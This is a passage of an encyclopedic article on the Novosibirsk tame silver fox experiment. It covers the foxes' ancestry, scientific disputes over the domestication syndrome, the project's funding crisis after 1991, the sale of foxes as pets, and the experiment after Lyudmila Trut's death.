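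Genetic evidence supports the foxes' Canadian ancestry. Mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to offspring, showed that all 24 foxes sampled from the experiment had Canadian maternal ancestors, mostly from the east. Rando, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Missing history of a modern domesticate*, extended the comparison to 369 foxes from ten farm populations and found only North American maternal lines. Most were consistent with an origin in eastern Canada, and a few were typical of Alaska or the west. Trut co-authored the paper, so the two camps no longer disagree about the ancestry.

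In 1999 Trut argued against the idea that strong selection on any complex trait disrupts an animal's other traits. If that were so, she wrote, 130 foxes from, say, North America would have produced a completely different set of novelties. But the founders' ancestors did come from North America, and Canadian breeders already knew several of the Siberian novelties. This complicates her objection, because one would expect such an overlap if the rival explanation were right. Her remaining evidence against that explanation was the resemblance between different domestic species, which Lord and colleagues also dispute.

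### Three tests

Lord and colleagues proposed that a trait should count as part of the domestication syndrome only if it passes three tests:

1. **Onset:** the trait appears, or at least quickly becomes more common, when selection for tameness begins.
2. **Frequency:** it is significantly more common in the selected population.
3. **Association:** within that population, the tamer animals are the ones more likely to have it.

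No trait in the foxes passed all three tests. Lord and colleagues then checked the published evidence on seven other species, including dogs, cats, pigs and rabbits, and found none that met the standard either.

Many of the failures are gaps in the data, which weakens this result. They found no data on association for any of the fox traits, and no reports of statistical significance for frequency. A trait can also pass the onset test if it existed earlier and then spread quickly. White patches might pass in this way, and Trut never presented them as wholly new. She wrote that *Star* occasionally appeared in farmed foxes and that Belyaev had expected it to become more common.

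The timing of breeding may also be linked to tameness. Lord and colleagues mention an early study in which less fearful foxes bred earlier, and foxes that became more fearful with age stopped breeding early. They suggest that stress suppresses breeding in captivity, which would make early breeding a direct effect of calmness rather than a separate trait that changed along with it.

Lord and colleagues favour genetic drift over selection for tameness as the explanation for the spread of the white patches. The foxes had passed through at least three population bottlenecks: the first Canadian farms, the export to Russia and Belyaev's choice of founders. The researchers think chance alone could explain even large genetic differences between the tame and unselected foxes.

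Genetic drift could have made white patches more common in the tame line, but not easily. Drift has no preferred direction, so on average it leaves a variant as common as it was before. A variant can therefore become twelve times as common by chance in at most one case in twelve. If the founders had white patches about as often as the unselected foxes do, drift would need some luck to produce the tame line's 12 percent. Chance becomes a more plausible explanation because researchers listed the traits that had spread and had no reason to list those that had faded. However, the College of Agricultural, Consumer & Environmental Sciences at the University of Illinois reports that the Novosibirsk foxes are among the most genetically diverse captive populations, probably because of careful breeding, which is evidence against very strong drift.

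Genetic drift could have spread the new traits even if, as Trut argues, the founders could not have carried some of them unseen. Canadian breeders had seen these traits and written about them, and a visible variant can drift as easily as a hidden one. Lord and colleagues also raise the possibility that the staff knew which traits Belyaev expected and scored pups with those traits, such as a white star, slightly more favorably.

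### Replies to the critique

The critique drew several replies in the same journal. According to Gleeson and Wilson's summary, Zeder (2020) argued in *Straw Foxes* that finding traits of the domestication syndrome in the founding foxes cannot show that the syndrome does not exist. The Canadian foxes had already gone through decades of captivity, in which calmer females probably raised more young, so the syndrome may have begun during that time. This is a fair defence of the syndrome, but it makes the Siberian experiment less special, because the traits would then have appeared before anyone in Novosibirsk selected for tameness. White markings are poor evidence in any case, since the Canadian breeders wanted them.

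Trut and colleagues also defended the experiment in a letter. Lord's group answered both letters in *Reply to Zeder and Trut et al* (2020), whose subtitle describes the syndrome as "an attractive hypothesis in need of evidence".

Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, accepted some of the points about the foxes' origins but thought the three tests too strict. They argued that a syndrome can be a set of shared traits whatever their cause, and that domestic animals share a small core of such traits. But they agreed with Lord that there is little evidence for pleiotropy, on which Belyaev's explanation depended.

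One trait in the proposed core of domestication syndrome is a smaller brain, which the tame foxes do not have. In *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, Lord, Larson and Karlsson objected that many studies of brain size compare domestic animals with the wrong wild ones. Researchers had compared horses with Przewalski's horses, which descend from early domestic horses, and alpacas with guanacos, although alpacas descend from vicuñas. Lord, Larson and Karlsson accept only tameness as universal, and they point out that it is part of what "domesticated" means. Their objections show that the evidence for smaller brains is poor, but they do not rule out that brains shrank.

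### Later evidence

Gleeson and Wilson accept that domestic animals share traits but deny that tameness is the underlying cause. In their view, captivity disrupts reproduction in similar ways in every species. Males no longer win mates by fighting, and females have fewer males to choose from. Food is plentiful and predators are absent, but mothers have to cope with the stress of living near people. They argue that these shared pressures produce the shared traits, without any gene that links coats to behaviour.

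The best example offered by Belyaev's critics is an old experiment by Helen King and Henry Donaldson, who bred wild-caught Norway rats in captivity for 25 generations. Only six of the 20 wild females bred at first. Nobody tried to tame the rats or deliberately selected them for calmness, but later generations lost their fear of people, and some had piebald coats and stubby tails. The experiment is weaker evidence against Belyaev than it looks, because captivity itself was selecting for calmness if frightened females failed to raise young.

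Gleeson and Wilson also note that traits of domestication appear in the aggressive foxes, which is hard to explain if selection for tameness alone produces those traits. But their own proposal, that the traits come from disrupted reproduction, does not readily explain why white patches are twelve times as common in the tame line as in the unselected foxes. Both groups lived in cages, ate farm food and had their mates chosen by people.

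The most direct new test of the link between tameness and physical traits used red junglefowl, the wild ancestor of the chicken. In *Selection for Tameness in Red Junglefowl Recapitulates Genetic Loci*, Guerrero-Bosagna, Pértille and colleagues (2025) bred one line for high fear of humans and another for low fear over eight generations, then crossed the lines and interbred the offspring. As in the fox crosses, traits that had come to differ between the lines by chance should then separate from tameness, while traits tied to it by pleiotropy or linkage should stay with it.

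The team found 14 places in the genome linked to fear of humans, though only two met the stricter statistical threshold. In eight clusters, these places lay close to others linked to the size of the brain or its parts. An earlier cross between junglefowl and domestic chickens had linked 20 places to the brain, and 13 of them fell within these clusters. Selection for tameness may therefore have acted on some of the same stretches of DNA as domestication did.

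The cross could not separate pleiotropy from linkage. In the birds, only the size of the cerebellum correlated significantly with any measure of fear, and it explained about 3 percent of the variation in a startle test. The study also examined only brains, so it does not explain the changes in the foxes' coats, tails and ears.

Biologists still disagree about whether genes for tameness made white patches and curled tails more common in the foxes. The existing crosses between tame and aggressive foxes could be used to test this. If white-marked foxes in the second generation were friendlier than their plain littermates, chance would be a poor explanation. Nobody had used the crosses to check when Lord and colleagues reviewed the subject, but researchers had studied rats bred for tameness and found that white spotting and tameness were not inherited together. Biologists also disagree about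 whether domestic mammals share much besides tameness. That question is harder to answer because it requires better comparisons with wild ancestors, many of which are extinct.

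## Funding after 1991, fox sales and life with people

By the 1990s Trut's team was excluding nearly nine in ten pups from breeding. Trut wrote in 1999 that the institute had once covered most of the experiment's expenses by selling the pelts of foxes culled from the herd. State science budgets helped cover the rest.

The fur trade also gave the project some political protection. In Scientific American's *Dogging It* (2017), Dugatkin says that fox and mink furs were among the Soviet Union's few reliable sources of Western money, so Lysenko's followers were more likely to leave a fox breeder alone. According to Russian Life's *A Soviet Fox for Post-Soviet Man* (2019), however, the tame foxes' coats were not particularly luxuriant, perhaps because nobody had chosen their parents for fur.

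### The crisis of the 1990s

State funding for science shrank after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and the institute considered closing the farm. The researchers went home each evening unsure whether the foxes would be alive in the morning, according to Science First Hand. Lee and Aaron Dugatkin's Scientific American obituary of Trut, *The Daring Russian Geneticist Whose Experiments on Silver Foxes Explained Domestication*, describes her team standing by the road near the farm and waving down cars to ask for donations.

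The breeding herd numbered 700 in 1996. In 1998, with no money for feed or wages, the institute cut it to 100. Income from pelts had almost disappeared by then, and a smaller herd would produce fewer surplus foxes to sell.

Trut described the crisis at the end of her 1999 article in *American Scientist*. She wrote that the experiment's future was in doubt for the first time in 40 years, overlooking the party inspection of 1959. She said the project increasingly depended on outside funding while Russian budgets were shrinking and changes in the grant system were making long experiments harder to sustain. The Dugatkins credit the article with attracting enough publicity and money to save the experiment, but they do not name the donors or the amounts.

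The relief was probably temporary. *Taming the Wild* (Ratliff 2011) reports that Trut was still in danger of having to close the experiment at the start of the twenty-first century. Around that time Anna Kukekova, a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell University, read about the farm's troubles and joined the project. She had help from Gordon Lark, a biologist at the University of Utah, and a grant from the US National Institutes of Health, which was interested in what the foxes might reveal about the genetics of human social behaviour. Even so, Trut told Ratliff that her team was "just doing our best to preserve our population".

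By August 2016 the farm had 270 tame vixens and 70 tame males, about half the 700 foxes Trut reported for 1996, though her figure may have included foxes from other lines. In 2014, officials said that the number of foxes had never fallen and was stable at about 2,000. They may have been counting every animal on the farm, since 270 vixens with four or five pups each would produce more than a thousand young a year. But their claim that the number never fell contradicts Trut, who had to reduce the herd.

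### What the cut could do to the line

A small herd loses genetic variation to drift faster than a large one. The expected loss is

share of variation lost per generation = 1 / (2 × effective population size)

The effective population size is usually smaller than a head count, partly because herds have fewer males than females. If the sexes are unequal but the animals otherwise breed at random, it is

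4 × males × females / (males + females).

Trut does not say how many of the remaining 100 foxes were male. If the ratio was the same as among her 130 founders, there were about 23 males and 77 vixens. That gives an effective population size of 71, which would lose 0.7 percent of its genetic variation per generation, compared with 0.1 percent for a herd of 700 with the same ratio. Over five generations, the herd of 100 would lose about 3.5 percent. The real loss was probably greater, because some foxes leave many more offspring than others, but a breeding line can survive losses of this size.

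Rare traits were more likely to be lost. Floppy ears occurred in 23 of every 10,000 tame foxes, so a random selection of 100 would include no floppy-eared fox about four times in five. White patches occurred in 12 percent and would almost certainly survive, but the number of white-marked foxes in the hundred could easily range from 6 to 18 by chance. A change in how common these traits were after 1998 could therefore be unrelated to tameness. Johnson and colleagues later found considerable genetic diversity in the tame line, which suggests that the cut did no drastic damage overall.

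### Selling the foxes

By 1999 the institute had sold some foxes to Scandinavian fur breeders. Animal-rights groups were pressing these breeders to develop animals that did not suffer stress in captivity, and the tame foxes had unusually low levels of stress hormones. Finland had a colony of tame foxes, but it had apparently died out by 2006.

Trut also planned to market pups as house pets. In 2011 Ratliff found the institute still seeking permits to sell surplus tame foxes in Russia and abroad. For decades it had been selling fur farms the foxes that were neither friendly enough nor aggressive enough for research. Trut found choosing these foxes so painful that she left it to others and stayed away from the farm at selection time.

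According to Russian Life, foxes with vaccination certificates could be sold as pets within Russia from 2011. Anastasia, a fox owner in Moscow, says that by 2019 a fox from Novosibirsk cost at least 50,000 roubles (then about $760), while Saltykovsky, a fur farm outside Moscow, charged 10,000 roubles for an ordinary one. She says the institute regards its foxes as intellectual property and sells only neutered animals. Young pups cannot be neutered, so buyers receive older foxes, which are harder to train.

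Neutering prevents buyers from starting rival breeding programmes. It also means that foxes sold as pets cannot continue the line if disease wipes out the Novosibirsk herd, which was one of the arguments for selling them.

Between 2010 and 2012 a firm called SibFox advertised the institute's foxes abroad for about $6,000 each, but it is unclear whether any customer received one. US officials confiscated two foxes at the border, and the animals ended up at a zoo in Austin, Texas. By 2023 the institute had exported 12 sterilised foxes to a canid education centre in Santa Ysabel, California. No reliable report gives the total number of foxes the institute has sold, or shows whether Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and the resulting sanctions stopped further exports.

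### Pushinka and the pet foxes

Trut had lived with a fox long before the institute sold any as pets. Pushinka ("fluff") was the most affectionate fox on the farm, and Trut moved with her into a small house there to see whether a fox bred for tameness would become attached to a particular person, as a dog does. Nautilus' *How We Really Tamed the Dog*, an extract from Trut and Dugatkin's book, dates the move to spring 1974, but Science First Hand gives March 1975.

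Pushinka was pregnant, and on the first day she would not eat or keep still. That night Trut's daughter and a friend slept on the floor, and the vixen crept under their blanket and fell asleep. When Pushinka gave birth, she carried a newborn pup to Trut's feet. Trut was afraid it would catch cold, so she scolded the vixen and put the pup back in the nest. Pushinka kept bringing her pups out until Trut laid a warm mat beside her own bed. Pushinka then moved the whole litter there. The researchers had not expected this, since tame vixens could guard newborns aggressively.

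Pushinka also came when called and went for walks without a lead. When a new gatekeeper visited the house, she greeted him with abrupt, bark-like calls. Kukekova told Ratliff that the tame foxes reminded her of golden retrievers, which hardly distinguish strangers from people they know. If Pushinka was warning Trut about a stranger, she may have learned to tell the difference by living in a household.

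Pushinka is weak evidence about the tame line as a whole. The researchers had picked an exceptional animal, and no unselected fox lived in the house under the same conditions. Trut, the main observer, was also the person Pushinka became attached to.

But other tame foxes lived successfully with people. In the 1970s a worker took home a fox named Coca and walked it without a lead. When Trut objected that the institute would lose its animal, the worker whistled and the fox came straight back. Trut and other researchers raised several pups at home or in the laboratory, and she described them as "as devoted as dogs but as independent as cats". Ratliff's interpreter adopted two foxes, which jumped on her back at feeding time and sat while she petted them. The Express Tribune's *Siberian scientists breeding foxes for pets eye human link* (2020) describes Plombir, a white fox from the experiment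 that walked on a lead and obeyed its owners' commands in return for treats.

Foxes are still difficult pets. Russian Life reports that they are hyperactive and anxious, and that some strangle themselves with their collars, fall victim to stray dogs or run away. Yevgeny Mikhnin, who moderates an online group for fox owners, bought his own fox in Novosibirsk but believes a buyer there could get an aggressive one. Some owners abandon their foxes once they discover how much work the animals are.

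Anastasia's own fox, Aska, had lived in several homes before Anastasia got her. Aska became briefly famous in 2018, when a video showed her riding the Moscow metro on Anastasia's shoulders. Anastasia says that learning to manage foxes took a great deal of time and money. She seems to have bought Aska second-hand rather than from the institute. If Aska came from an ordinary fur farm, her calmness on a crowded train shows how tame a fox can become without being bred for tameness. The experiments with foster mothers and transplanted embryos are therefore much better evidence of inherited tameness than a well-behaved pet from Novosibirsk, which is poor evidence.

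### Domesticated, or only born tame?

Trut called the foxes "unmistakably domesticated". She reported that several had escaped from the farm for days at a time but all eventually returned, and she thought they probably could not have survived in the wild. Their return suggests that they depended on people, but any fox raised in a cage might come back because it was hungry, and Trut did not report what happened when less friendly foxes escaped.

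She also believed that the tame line could no longer return to being wild. Some foxes that fell short of the elite class had been bred for commercially useful traits, and their descendants stayed tame for many generations. But their breeders were not selecting against tameness. The tame line still has plenty of genetic variation, so breeding from its least friendly members would probably make later generations less tame.

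Lord and colleagues argue that it is circular to call the foxes domesticated because they show the domestication syndrome, since biologists often cite the same foxes as proof that the syndrome exists. To use the foxes to test whether domestication produces floppy ears and white patches, biologists need another reason for calling them domesticated.

Behaviour could provide that reason, but Lord and colleagues argue that, in that case, the Canadian fur farms may have completed the transition before Belyaev began. Even that change may have been small, because wild foxes often live close to people, sometimes using cat doors to reach dens under houses, and people can tame them.

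Domestication can also involve more than becoming friendly to people. Some of the strongest signs of selection in dogs are in genes for digesting starch, presumably because dogs adapted to human food. The Novosibirsk foxes were under no comparable pressure to adapt to eating human leftovers, since the farm fed both the tame and the unselected animals.

Lord and colleagues instead call a population domesticated if it lives alongside people or otherwise relies on surroundings people have altered. The tame foxes would qualify by this standard, but so would the aggressive line, which depends just as much on its keepers. Lord and colleagues leave open whether farm foxes should count as domesticated.

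The tame line counts as domesticated in the broader sense that animals kept by people have undergone inherited change. Unselected farm foxes probably count too, though they have changed less. Dugatkin calls the tame foxes a domesticated species but concedes that they are "not dramatically different" genetically from wild foxes. "Species" is too strong a word for a line of red foxes, but "domesticated" is reasonable if it refers to their inherited friendliness and dependence on people. They are not equivalent to dogs, which have adapted to living with people over thousands of years.

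### The project after Trut

By the experiment's sixtieth year, Trut rarely saw the foxes, and younger staff worked at the farm. Selection had become less informative because every fox now counted as elite under the original criteria. Science First Hand reports that further progress would require new criteria and many more foxes living with people, as Pushinka had done. The institute could hardly find anyone willing to do such demanding work.

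Trut, who died on 9 October 2024, had told the Dugatkins, "I want my foxes to live forever." Their obituary of her does not name a successor, and it is unclear who leads the experiment now.

Research on the foxes has continued since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In *Putative Locus for Cranial Size Variability of the Fox (Vulpes vulpes)* (2023), Kharlamova, Shikhevich and colleagues studied skull shape in three fox populations, including the tame line. The team included Kukekova, by then at the University of Illinois, so Russian and American researchers were still publishing together, although they may have collected the data before the invasion. In 2026 Besogonova, Mukhamedshina and Kostitsyna published a Russian study of how silver foxes undergoing domestication solve difficult tasks in ordinary and enriched surroundings. Mukhamedshina works at the Novosibirsk institute.

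There is no reliable recent figure for the size of the herd. The count of 340 tame breeding foxes is now ten years old.
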